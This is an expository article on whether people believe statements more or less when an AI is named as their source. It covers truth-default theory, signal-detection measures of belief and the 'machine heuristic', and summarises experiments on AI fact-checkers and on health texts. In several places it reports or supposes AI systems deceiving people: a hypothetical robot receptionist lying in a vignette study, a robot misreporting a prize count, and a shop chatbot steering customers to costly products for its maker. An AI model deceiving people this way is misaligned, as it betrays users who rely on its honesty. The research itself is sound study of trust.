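# Do People Believe a Statement More or Less When It Is Attributed to an AI?

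## Truth bias and how to measure a change in it

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true regardless of whether they are. Researchers measure it as the share of all statements that people judge true. In decades of experiments, mostly with human speakers, that share has usually been above half. As AI systems write more of what people read, researchers have started to ask whether readers believe a statement as readily when they think an AI made it.

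In the basic experiment, two groups read the same sentence, such as "Lake Baikal holds about a fifth of the world's unfrozen fresh surface water." Each group also sees a source label, a notice about who produced the content. The label names a person as the writer for one group and an AI system for the other. Suppose that 80% of the first group believe the sentence, but only 71% of the second group do. Because both groups read the same words, the label must account for the gap.

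It is harder to say what changed in the readers. Some may expect an AI to get figures wrong, and others may suspect that the company behind it wants to mislead them. The label may also have made readers question a sentence they would otherwise have accepted without thinking, or prompted them to recall what they know about lakes. Any of these could lower belief in the Baikal sentence, which is true. But a reader who checks sentences against memory should reject more false ones and still accept most true ones, while a reader who has only become warier will reject more of both.

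### Why people believe by default

The best-known explanation of truth bias comes from the communication researcher Timothy Levine. His *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) describes a state of mind called the truth-default, in which a listener accepts a statement without considering that it might be false.

Truth bias is therefore different from the truth-default. Truth bias is a number that an experimenter can count, and the truth-default is one possible cause of it. People who have considered that a message might be a lie and ruled it out also add to the count. To detect the default itself, a researcher has to observe people before anyone asks them about honesty. David Clare did this in a study that Levine's article summarizes. Participants met true and false messages, in person or on video, and some of them wrote down their thoughts before the experimenter raised the subject of honesty.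 Fewer than 5% of those participants mentioned honesty or deception. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) adds that researchers often plant assistants who pose as fellow participants, and that the real participants almost never suspect them.

People leave the truth-default when something gives them cause to. Levine calls such an event or cue a trigger, and the 2014 article lists five kinds:

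- an apparent motive to deceive
- behavior that people associate with dishonesty
- content that contradicts itself
- content that conflicts with what the listener already knows
- a warning from a third party.

A weak trigger may have no effect, because the grounds for doubt must pass a suspicion threshold before a person stops believing a statement. Past that threshold, the listener suspends belief and looks for evidence. The listener concludes that the speaker is lying only after the evidence passes a second, higher threshold. According to Levine, people do not stay between the two thresholds for long. They either find enough evidence to call the statement a lie or gradually go back to believing it.

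There is good evidence that a motive to lie triggers doubt. In three experiments by Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair, people believed almost every confession of wrongdoing but doubted denials more often, since a guilty person has a reason to deny and an innocent one has no obvious reason to confess. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports a similar pattern for statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no background information judged all three statements they read to be truthful. Information that suggested a motive to lie lowered belief, except when the statement was of high quality.

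It is less clear whether the words "written by AI" are a trigger. A reader who has heard that chatbots invent facts may take the label as a warning. Another may take it as a plain note about authorship, or may even become less wary, assuming that machines are objective and accurate (the machine heuristic). According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), knowing that a speaker is a well-known politician is not enough to make people consider whether a statement is true, so an AI label may not be enough either.

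In the web overview *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls first attributing truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking, and later dropping the name "Truth Bias Theory" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

The first is that communication would hardly work without truth bias. In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks the reader to imagine a world in which nobody could presume that others were honest. People would have to assess every piece of information they received, and they would get little else done. Being fooled by an occasional lie is tolerable by comparison.

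The second part concerns the base rate, the share of statements in a setting that are true. Most people are honest most of the time, and a small number of prolific liars tell most of the lies. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero. If 95% of what a person hears in a day is honest, someone who believes all of it will be right 95% of the time.

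Counting right answers treats believing a lie and doubting a truth as equally bad, but one may do more harm than the other. Losing one's savings to a fraud is worse than doubting a true remark about the weather. Levine's 2021 commentary therefore advises trust only where most statements are honest and being fooled does little harm. Suspicion helps where deception is common or does serious damage.

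Truth bias can be explained without a default. A listener might consider each statement, find nothing useful in it either way, and rely on the experience that most people tell the truth. The two accounts predict much the same share of belief for human speakers, but their predictions can differ for AI. If belief is a default, readers should believe a statement from an AI until something triggers suspicion. If belief is a judgment from experience, it depends on how often readers think AI systems are right, and a reader with a poor opinion of them will believe less from the start. Clare's result favors the default, at least for conversation between people, because so few participants were thinking about honesty.

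### How people do when someone asks them to judge

Markowitz and Hancock (2023), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, give a recent human baseline. They had people and large language models make nearly 1,000 judgments about whether messages were honest. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to guessing, and judged 59% to 64% of the messages honest.

The title of that paper can mislead a reader interested in source labels, because the paper studied AI models as judges of what humans had said. The models called 67% to 99% of messages honest. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found a weaker truth bias in models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Neither result is evidence of how much people believe AI.

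Older research agrees with the human figures. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than 200 studies in 2006. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that, in their analysis, people without special training judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognized 61% of the true statements as true but only 47% of the lies as lies, and they judged about 57% of all statements true. Researchers call the gap between 61% and 47% the veracity effect. It follows almost directly from truth bias, because a person who says "true" more often will be right more often about true statements and wrong more often about lies.

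Police officers and others who deal with possible liars at work do not detect lies significantly better than other people, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), although structured methods of interviewing and of analyzing what people say can bring accuracy to around 70%. Levine argues that lies are hard to detect because how honest people seem has little to do with how honest they are. Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies later, through a confession or evidence.

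The baseline also depends on the setting. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, had 51 adults play a game in small groups. On each turn, a card told one player to give a true or false opinion on a topic, such as whether to ban smoking in public places, and to argue for it for about 20 seconds. The others marked "truth" or "lie." The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each stood to win £50. Overall accuracy was the usual 54%, but players judged only 46.7% of the statements true, a slight bias towards disbelief. Levine reports never having seen this in his own data. The difference probably arose because players knew that lying was part of the game and that being fooled could lose them a prize.

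An experiment on AI labels therefore needs its own readers who see the same items under a human label. A researcher cannot compare belief in AI-labeled text from a new experiment with the 60% figure for humans in the literature.

Asking "Is this true or false?" also brings the possibility of falsehood to mind, and Levine's 2014 article argues that truth bias would be much higher if experiments did not do this. A label study that asks everyone this question has therefore probably moved both groups out of the truth-default before it measures anything. Such a study can show how the label changes a considered judgment, but not whether the label alone would have made anyone stop and consider. Testing that would require something closer to Clare's method, in which readers list their thoughts without being asked about truth.

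### Honest speakers and accurate ones

Levine built truth-default theory for speakers who can intend to deceive. It defines deception as misleading someone with intent, awareness or purpose, and counts all other communication as honest. Levine wrote in the 2014 article that honest communication "need not be fully accurate." Markowitz and colleagues make the same distinction in their work on political fact-checking. A politician who believes a false claim and repeats it has said something false without lying.

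A listener can make two presumptions about a speaker. The presumption of honesty is that the speaker does not intend to mislead, and the presumption of accuracy is that what the speaker says is correct, whatever the intent. A witness with poor eyesight may deserve the presumption of honesty but not of accuracy. Someone who selects true facts to create a false impression is dishonest even though each sentence is accurate.

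Lie-detection experiments seldom need to distinguish whether a statement is true from whether the speaker is honest. In the game that Wright and colleagues ran, players knew their own opinions, so every false statement was also a lie. Truth bias in Levine's work is therefore the share of messages that people judge honest. With an AI, the two answers can differ. A reader may think that a chatbot has no wish to deceive anyone and still expect it to get the date of a treaty wrong. A study that measures perceived honesty and one that measures perceived truth can therefore reach opposite results about the same AI without either being mistaken.

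Not all of the triggers for suspicion carry over to an AI speaker. A warning or a conflict with known facts can raise suspicion of any source. But to suspect a motive, a reader has to think that someone has one, whether the AI itself or the company that runs it. A false statement from an AI could therefore meet less resistance than a human lie in this respect, because readers may see no reason for anyone to have made it.

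Levine (2026) has since applied the theory directly to AI in *Automated Trust*, an essay that begins with students who used hallucinated references, which cite works that an AI made up. The theory has to be extended to cover this case, because a student may not know that the reference is false, and there need not be a liar at all. The essay also discusses recent experiments in which AI tried to detect human lies. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies of this kind with one of Google's Gemini models, whose best result was 57.7%.

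The 2026 essay keeps the theory's central claim that people do not consider whether information is true unless something triggers doubt, which leaves them open to misinformation. The 2014 article based its reason for trust on the premise that most communication is honest. The essay instead says that most information is accurate enough, and that fact-checking is the best test when it is not. The new wording can apply to AI, because a system can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not it can lie.

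The new premise needs its own support, however. People are mostly honest because they usually lack a reason to lie and because parents, religions and laws discourage lying, but these reasons don't make a language model accurate. Its accuracy depends on the system and on what people ask it, so believing it by default needs a separate justification in each setting. Levine has also been less optimistic about AI than about people. In TSPR's *Studying deception researcher says pay attention to the substance of what's said* (2024), a radio station's report on a public lecture, Levine calls the trade-off of trusting others "more than worth it" but warns that people will become more vulnerable as AI fakes improve.

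### The measures

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of statements that a reader judges correctly. Hee Sun Park and Levine showed in 2001 how it depends on the base rate:

accuracy = P(judged true | true) × base rate + P(judged false | false) × (1 − base rate)

The first term is the chance that the reader believes a true statement, multiplied by the share of statements that are true. The second is the chance that the reader rejects a false statement, multiplied by the share that are false. Because people are better at recognizing truths than lies, accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of true statements grows.

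With the averages from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, accuracy is 54% when half of the statements are true and about 60% when nine in ten are. Accuracy is higher in the second case because the statements are easier to judge, not because the judges are more skilled. By the same formula, a person who believed everything would be more accurate than this average judge whenever more than about 55% of the statements were true.

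Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a label does, because it depends on both how well readers tell true from false and how ready they are to say "true." Wright and colleagues point out that a truth-biased judge who sees mostly true messages will score above 50% without any ability to detect lies. They recommend signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell true from false separately from the readiness to say "true."

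In this model, every statement gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of truth. True statements give a stronger impression on average than false ones, though the impressions overlap a good deal. The reader sets a cut-off, believes every statement whose impression is above it and rejects the rest. Discrimination (d') is the distance between the average impressions that true and false statements give. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off.

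Both can be worked out from two percentages. Let H be the share of true statements that the reader believes and F the share of false statements that the reader believes. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. The formulas assume that the impressions of true and of false statements follow bell curves of equal width.

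A reader with a d' of 0 cannot tell true statements from false ones, and a higher d' means the reader is better at telling them apart. A negative c means the reader leans towards "true," a positive c means the reader leans towards "false," and a c of 0 means the reader leans neither way. The sign of c cannot always be compared directly across studies, because deception researchers often let H stand for lies that the judge calls lies, which reverses the sign.

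Bond and DePaulo's averages give an H of 61% and an F of 53%, since people who catch 47% of lies believe the other 53%. These give a d' of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18. The average judge in these experiments distinguishes very little between truths and lies, and leans moderately towards belief.

In many experiments, readers rate credibility on a scale and give no true-or-false answers, so these formulas don't apply as they stand. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that researchers report such results as the difference between ratings of true and false statements, and not call them accuracy. When readers do give true-or-false answers, it recommends reporting accuracy separately for truths and lies, along with the proportions of truths and lies if these are unequal.

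### What a change of label can do

A reader who sees a mix of true and false statements attributed to a human might believe 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, d' is 0.84 and c is −0.42. This reader tells true statements from false ones fairly well and leans clearly towards belief.

Suppose an AI label only makes the reader warier. The criterion c rises by 0.3, from −0.42 to −0.12, and d' stays at 0.84. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and z(F) = −d'/2 − c = −0.42 + 0.12 = −0.30. The reader now believes about 71% of true statements and 38% of false ones, which is fewer of each than before, but is no better at telling them apart.

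Whether this wariness helps the reader depends on the base rate of true statements. If 90% of the statements are true, accuracy under the human label is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 77%. Under the AI label it falls to about 70%, because the reader rejects many more true statements and catches only a few more false ones. If only 10% are true, accuracy rises from 53% to about 63%. If half are true, it barely changes, from 65% to 66%. The break-even point in this example is about 56% true statements, so the same wariness would make readers less accurate with an AI that is usually right and more accurate with one that is usually wrong.

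The base rate also affects truth bias when a researcher measures it as the share of statements judged true. This reader judges 77% of human-labeled statements true in the mostly true set and 53% in the mostly false set, using the same criterion for both. Two studies can therefore report very different levels of belief in AI only because one used more false statements.

Suspicion of a human speaker shifts the criterion and little else. Steven McCornack and Levine found in 1990 that warning people about possible deception reduces truth bias without removing it. Later work, reviewed in Levine's 2021 commentary, found that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Lasting differences in how trusting people are seem to work the same way. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a large replication found that more trusting people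 were more truth-biased but neither better nor worse at detecting deception.

One conspicuous exception is *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020), which reported that distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, while trusting participants rated liars as more deceitful. In signal-detection terms, distrust would have pushed discrimination below zero. Stel and colleagues attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that they avoid eye contact. Levine disputes the result in a commentary, arguing that gaze, blinking and posture are almost unrelated to honesty, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance but not below it. He suggests that the small number of speakers in the study may have been unusual, with nervous truth-tellers or smooth liars among them. Levine is defending his own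 theory, but hundreds of earlier results support his position.

None of this settles how readers treat an AI label. They might respond to it as they do to a warning about a human speaker, or it might prompt them to check facts, which could make them better at discriminating between true and false statements. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a related question, whether teaching people about generative AI helps them tell true from false, and found that this information made news less believable. That effect would be useful if only false stories lost credibility, but harmful if genuine reporting lost as much.

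The table compares the reader in the worked example with two other readers who see the AI label. All three believe 71% of the true statements, but they differ in how many of the false ones they believe.

| Reader | True statements believed | False statements believed | d' | c | Accuracy if 90% are true | Accuracy if 10% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 77% | 53% |
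| AI label, warier only | 71% | 38% | 0.84 | −0.12 | 70% | 63% |
| AI label, warier and better at judging | 71% | 20% | 1.38 | 0.15 | 72% | 79% |
| AI label, worse at judging | 71% | 50% | 0.54 | −0.27 | 69% | 52% |

An experiment that showed only true statements, like the Baikal sentence, would find the same drop in belief, from 80% to 71%, for all three. It could show that the label lowered belief, but not whether readers had become generally suspicious, better at judging or worse at it, because that also depends on how often they believed false statements. An experiment that showed only false statements would have the same problem. A drop in belief from 50% to 38% could reflect better judgment or general suspicion, depending on how many true statements the same readers rejected. To separate suspicion from judgment, an experiment has to show true and false statements under both labels and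 measure belief in each kind separately.

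## The assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased

According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a source label supplies a category but no evidence. For example, the label "written by AI" gives a reader no information about how much water Lake Baikal holds. Readers fill in the rest from what they already believe about machines. If they rely on the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased, they may trust a sentence before examining it. On its own, then, the heuristic should make an AI label raise belief.

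### From the cue to the judgment

The idea comes from a theory of online credibility that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar set out in *The MAIN Model* (2008). Online information often passes through several people or organizations. For example, a friend forwards a post that quotes a newspaper, which took the story from a wire service. It is hard to say who the source is, and nobody has time to check everything, so people rely on surface features of the technology. Sundar sorts these into modality (such as text or video), agency, interactivity and navigability (hence "MAIN"). AI labels fall under agency, which concerns who or what appears to be the source.

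In the model, a feature of the technology acts as a cue that brings a stored rule to mind, and the rule influences how the reader judges the content. Sundar gives the example of a long message. The reader notices its length, recalls the rule that long arguments are strong, and concludes that this one is strong without evaluating it. With an AI label, the cue is the word "AI" and the rule is that machines are objective and accurate, so the reader concludes that the text is probably right, or at least unbiased.

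Three conditions must hold for the machine heuristic to operate. The reader must have the cue in mind while judging, so an unnoticed label has no effect. The heuristic must come to mind easily, which is more likely if the reader uses it often. It must also suit the task. "Machines are objective" is relevant to a choice of news stories but hardly to a letter of condolence. Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the heuristic, and thought that a sense of dealing with a social being might do more than the heuristic to make emotional content credible. A chatbot that apologizes and jokes may therefore bring the heuristic to mind less readily than a plain table of results.

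The rule can produce a snap judgment, but it can also bias a careful reading. Someone who expects objectivity might take an incorrect figure for a surprising finding. People are often unaware that they have used a rule, and can only report that a message feels credible. Researchers therefore learn little by asking readers why they believed something, and have to infer the rule's use from patterns in readers' judgments.

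Sundar's main evidence in 2008 was an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass. Participants read the same online news stories but were told different things about who had chosen them: news editors, other users, the computer or the participants themselves. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them, though their favorite source was other users. Sundar suggested that people probably saw the computer's choice as free from ideological bias.

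That explanation only partly fits the results. In an article for The Media Online (2016), Sundar recalls being surprised that participants gave similar ratings for believability, accuracy, fairness and objectivity whatever the source. If they had preferred the computer's stories because they thought a computer chose more objectively, the objectivity ratings should have differed too. The computer had also only selected the stories, so the experiment did not test whether people would believe a sentence more readily because a machine had written it.

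### The booking experiment

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the mechanism more directly. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was a machine for some participants and a human for others. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to provide them. Participants also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which measured how strongly they believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people.

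Overall, participants were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human. If a machine agent cues a stored rule, this preference should appear mainly among people who hold the rule, and it did. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to disclose to the machine, but the two groups did not differ in what they would disclose to the human, so strong believers were not simply more careless with their credit cards. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that the type of agent made no difference for people who did not hold the belief.

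This is good evidence that a cue and a prior belief work together, but Sundar and Kim measured the belief rather than assigning it, so strong believers may also have had better experiences with automated booking. Participants also only stated an intention, which is less of a commitment than entering a real card number.

The larger difficulty in applying this result to belief in statements is that the participants were trusting the machine to protect their data. Penn State's account suggests that people may think machines do not gossip and have no unlawful plans for their data, though Sundar warned that the people who run the machine may have such plans. These assumptions are about motive and discretion rather than accuracy, since a booking agent can keep a card number safe and still give the wrong departure time.

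### Measuring the belief

*Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) measured this belief with a shortened scale in two representative surveys of about 1,000 people each in Germany. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an AI performing a task is "unbiased," "error-free," "objective" and "accurate." The average was 3.46 in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 3.30 in mid-2023. The neutral midpoint was 3, so on average respondents leaned slightly towards the stereotype in both surveys.

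The average combines the belief that machines are impartial ("unbiased" and "objective") with the belief that they make few errors ("error-free" and "accurate"). Respondents who agreed with one adjective tended to agree with the others, so many people may not separate the two beliefs when a survey asks about AI in general. They may still separate them when considering a particular task.

Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a longer scale in *Machine heuristic*, using three surveys. They first asked 270 people to describe machines in an open-ended survey. They then surveyed 448 people to find groups of items that people answered in similar ways, and another 411 to check whether the same groups appeared in a new sample. The result was a seven-item scale of belief in the heuristic and six sets of descriptions that contribute to it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

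The paper defines the heuristic as an assumption that machines perform better than people. This covers more than accuracy, since a machine can also perform better by being faster or fairer. The list of descriptions is not wholly flattering. "Rigid," for example, can mean that a machine applies its rules evenly, but also that it cannot recognize an exception.

### The belief that machines lack judgment

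People also hold an opposite stereotype, the negative machine heuristic, which *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* defines as the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgments. The same AI label can activate either stereotype. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) reports that people trusted AI to moderate posts as much as they trusted humans, but that their trust depended on which stereotype came to mind. The test posts contained hate speech or suicidal thoughts, where a word-by-word reading can easily miss the meaning. According to Penn State, participants who added their own terms to the AI's list of words for classifying posts trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

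The task affects which stereotype people apply. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment by Marie Ozanne and colleagues in which participants saw a comment that a human, an AI or an unknown moderator had handled. Participants trusted all three about equally when the comment was clearly harassment, but questioned the AI's decision more when the comment was ambiguous.

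Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the two stereotypes to fact-checking in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 American adults social media posts with news headlines, some of which carried a notice that a fact-checker had found them false. The fact-checker was either human or AI, and it cited evidence that contradicted the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no reason. Each participant saw one of the six combinations.

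Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants, on average, trusted the two equally. They saw the AI as more objective and precise, which raised their trust, but also as lacking human judgment, which lowered it. Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, said these positive and negative views can cancel each other out. Participants preferred the AI for scanning posts for red flags, such as telltale wording, and humans for piecing together evidence from several sources.

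The averages would also be equal if the label had no effect, and with about 145 people per source, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Liao and colleagues' explanation is more plausible because both stereotypes predicted trust and the checking approach affected which stereotype people applied. Participants understood the evidence-based approach better than the wording-based one, but it was more likely to make them think a machine lacks judgment. Explaining how an AI reached its verdict may therefore remind readers of what they think it does badly.

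Other considerations can outweigh the favorable stereotype of machines. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), 480 people evaluated fact-checks by a human, an AI or both together. The AI fact-checks activated the machine heuristic more strongly than the human ones did, but participants still rated them lower in quality. Collaboration between a human and an AI raised the quality ratings, perhaps because participants thought the human supplied judgment the machine lacked.

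Trust in a fact-checker also differs from belief in the headline it checks. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports two large experiments in the United States and Britain that measured belief. AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news outlet's reputation. In these experiments, greater trust in the AI meant less belief in the story, because the AI had labeled the story false.

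### Health information in three formats

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, studied statements that seemed to come from an AI itself, rather than a fact-checker's judgments of other people's statements. They randomly assigned 405 people in Poland, mostly women and many of them students, to read health texts presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum. Everyone read two true texts and two false ones. The true texts were about warm foot baths for fever, for which the evidence is limited, and vitamin C's failure to prevent infections. The false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. After each text, participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

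| Format | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format did not significantly affect how credible readers found true texts. They found false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article, and most credible as a forum post. The gap between the ratings of true and false texts was about one point for articles, half a point for ChatGPT conversations and less than 0.4 points for forum posts. Averaged over all four texts, the ratings for the ChatGPT and article formats did not differ significantly. People who used language models more frequently did not rate the ChatGPT versions as more credible than less frequent users did.

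Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero kept the claims the same and matched the length and structure of the texts as closely as they could, but the formats differed in more than the source label. The article included a photograph and buttons for sharing. The forum post had voting controls and a username that suggested medical expertise, while the ChatGPT version had no pictures. Any of these differences could have changed how people read the text, so the results do not isolate the effect of the name "ChatGPT".

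The pattern also fits the machine heuristic poorly. A reader who thinks machines are accurate should rate both true and false texts higher when they come from a machine, but only the false texts got higher ratings. Their ratings also rose more in the forum format, where the apparent author was a person, than in the ChatGPT format. The authors suggest that fluent language may have hidden the errors in the conversational formats. But they matched the texts closely, so fluent wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The dialogue format may have made people less critical, or the article format may have made them more critical of odd claims. There were only two false texts, so the result could also depend on something particular to their topics, urine therapy and blood pressure.

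### Accurate, or only impartial?

People may think an AI is impartial and consistent without expecting its statements to be true. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight, for example, is impartial and consistent but always wrong. Much of the research does not separate beliefs about impartiality and consistency from beliefs about accuracy, because it combines them in one questionnaire or measures trust as a whole.

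In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) measured perceived accuracy and bias separately. They showed 233 people a tweet in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The claim in the tweet was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others. Participants rated the credibility of the source, as well as objectivity, bias and accuracy. Across the whole group, the type of source had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

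Participants who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic gave more favorable ratings on all four measures, and this seems to have depended little on whether the source was a human or a bot. Ratings of the two sources differed only among strong believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. In the booking experiment, by contrast, the belief did not affect how people treated the human agent. The newer study's questionnaire may have partly measured a general willingness to trust, which would raise ratings of any source.

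The case that people presume machines are impartial is strongest where they worry about someone's motives, such as when they hand over a credit card number or read political news. Zoizner and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued AI for seeming more neutral and objective than human journalists. But the similar ratings in the early news experiment and in the one by Jung and colleagues show that the presumption is not universal, even in these situations.

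People presume that machines are accurate for a narrower set of tasks, mainly those that seem to call for calculation or pattern matching. Liao's participants trusted AI to spot suspicious wording. In the German surveys, people were most willing to read AI-written weather forecasts and product descriptions, and least willing to read AI-written opinion pieces. They clearly preferred human authors on health and politics. Even on the topic most favorable to AI, only about a fifth said they would rather be informed by an AI than a human. Many had no preference on subjects such as sports results and share prices, which suggests that they thought a machine adequate but not necessarily better.

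People may also make this assumption about recommendations. In *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), participants in an online experiment liked video recommendations more when they thought a machine had made them, although the list included videos that broke content guidelines. But participants who trusted machines more viewed the machine's recommendations less favorably. The paper suggests that the machine fell short of their expectations. If so, they had expected it to perform well, not just to be neutral.

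The assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased does little to make people believe an AI when the task is to interpret an ambiguous remark or weigh conflicting evidence. Someone who thinks an AI cannot understand the question has little reason to trust its answer, even if they consider it neutral. This may be why people in Ozanne's experiment accepted the AI's decision in the clear case and doubted it in the ambiguous one.

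It is less clear whether people expect machines to be accurate on open factual questions, which they now often ask chatbots. Such questions have a right answer, as calculations do, but finding it may require the kind of judgment that people think machines lack. In the 2023 German survey, 56% of respondents rejected the statement that language-generating AI is always correct, 11% accepted it and 32% did not know. Among the 408 respondents who had used ChatGPT, about 32% agreed that they could rely on its answers when making decisions, and 24% disagreed. The German public therefore did not generally presume that chatbots were accurate, though AI systems have improved greatly since then and opinions may have changed.

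There is less evidence that people expect machines to be consistent. People who describe machines as rigid and fair may well expect them to treat similar cases the same way, but these studies did not ask participants whether they expected an AI to give the same answer twice. That expectation is more appropriate for a calculator or a program with fixed rules than for a language model. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle point out that a model such as ChatGPT does not follow transparent, predetermined rules and that nobody can fully predict its output.

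## Whether people think an AI can lie, and whether they presume it honest

A language model can give a false answer without anyone having lied, though readers may think otherwise. Whether they believe a statement from an AI depends largely on whether they think the system, or someone behind it, has a reason to mislead them. There are reasonable arguments that attributing a statement to an AI makes people believe it more, and reasonable arguments that it makes them believe it less.

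One prediction is that people will presume a machine honest because it has no motive to deceive. Listeners often begin to doubt a human speaker when they notice such a motive, but a machine has no money to gain and no misdeeds to hide. Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *Humanoid Robots*, derive this prediction from the machine heuristic. If people think a device has no agenda of its own, they should worry less about manipulation and find it more trustworthy than a person.

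One could also predict the opposite, because a reader who thinks about what keeps people honest has little reason to presume a chatbot honest. Someone who lies may lose friends or a job, and may feel guilty even if nobody finds out. A chatbot has no friends or job to lose, and a reader may doubt that it feels guilt. It may also serve its maker's interests. For example, a shop has a motive to make its chatbot recommend the most expensive vacuum cleaner, even if the chatbot has no motive of its own.

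Both predictions assume that people consider a machine's honesty at all. They may instead think that a machine, like a thermometer, has no mind and so can be neither honest nor dishonest. Someone with this view might rate a machine low on honesty without suspecting it of deception.

### Calling it a lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people apply the word "lie" to a robot as they do to a person. Kneer had 333 people in the United States read a short story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that Ken was an advanced robot that used AI and could make its own decisions. In the story, a guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want visitors, but tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In one version the manager is in her office. In the other she has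 gone out without Ken's knowledge, so Ken's statement is true by accident.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the two about equally on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants judged the human and the robot differently on one point. When the statement was accidentally true, Kneer's regression results imply that about 97% of participants thought the human had intended to deceive the guest, but only about 78% thought so of the robot. When it was false, the figure was about 84% for both. When the statement was true, participants could judge intent only from Ken's state of mind, and some seem to have been less willing to see a bad intention in a machine.

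Most people will therefore call a robot a liar if a story describes it as one. But the story told them what Ken knew and thought, so they did not have to decide whether a robot can think. Chatbot users are not told what the chatbot believes. Kneer also mentions an experiment on art in which people were unwilling to say that an AI wanted or intended to make a painting, even when they accepted the painting as art. How readily people attribute intentions to a machine seems to depend on the situation.

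Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an older experiment, with no narrator, in which college students went on a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. A robot called Robovie then misreported how many items they had found, which cost them the money. Most of the students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less than they would a person. The students knew the right number and had just lost a prize, which gave them two strong reasons for suspicion that someone asking a chatbot an ordinary question usually lacks.

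People may also hold a machine's developers responsible for its deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deception: a robot that misrepresented the outside world, one that hid an ability it had, or one that pretended to have an ability or feeling it lacked. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that participants accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not deception about the robot's own capabilities. They usually blamed third parties such as developers for the deceptions they found unacceptable. So a reader can think a chatbot is unable to lie and still suspect that it passes on a company's lies.

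### Competence, trustworthiness and goodwill

Finkel and Krämer compared people and machines that gave the same information. Their 338 participants in Germany watched a one-minute video about a 2019 reform of education policy. The presenter was one of three people, one of two humanoid robots (Pepper or Nao) or one of two smart speakers (an Amazon Echo Show or a Google Nest Mini). Some participants heard correct information about better financial support for students. Others heard the false claim that the government was about to reverse the reform and cut payments.

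Participants then rated the speaker's competence (knowledge and expertise), trustworthiness (honesty and independence from attempts to manipulate) and goodwill (concern for the listener's welfare). These ratings match the two presumptions only roughly, with competence closest to the presumption of accuracy, and trustworthiness and goodwill closer to the presumption of honesty.

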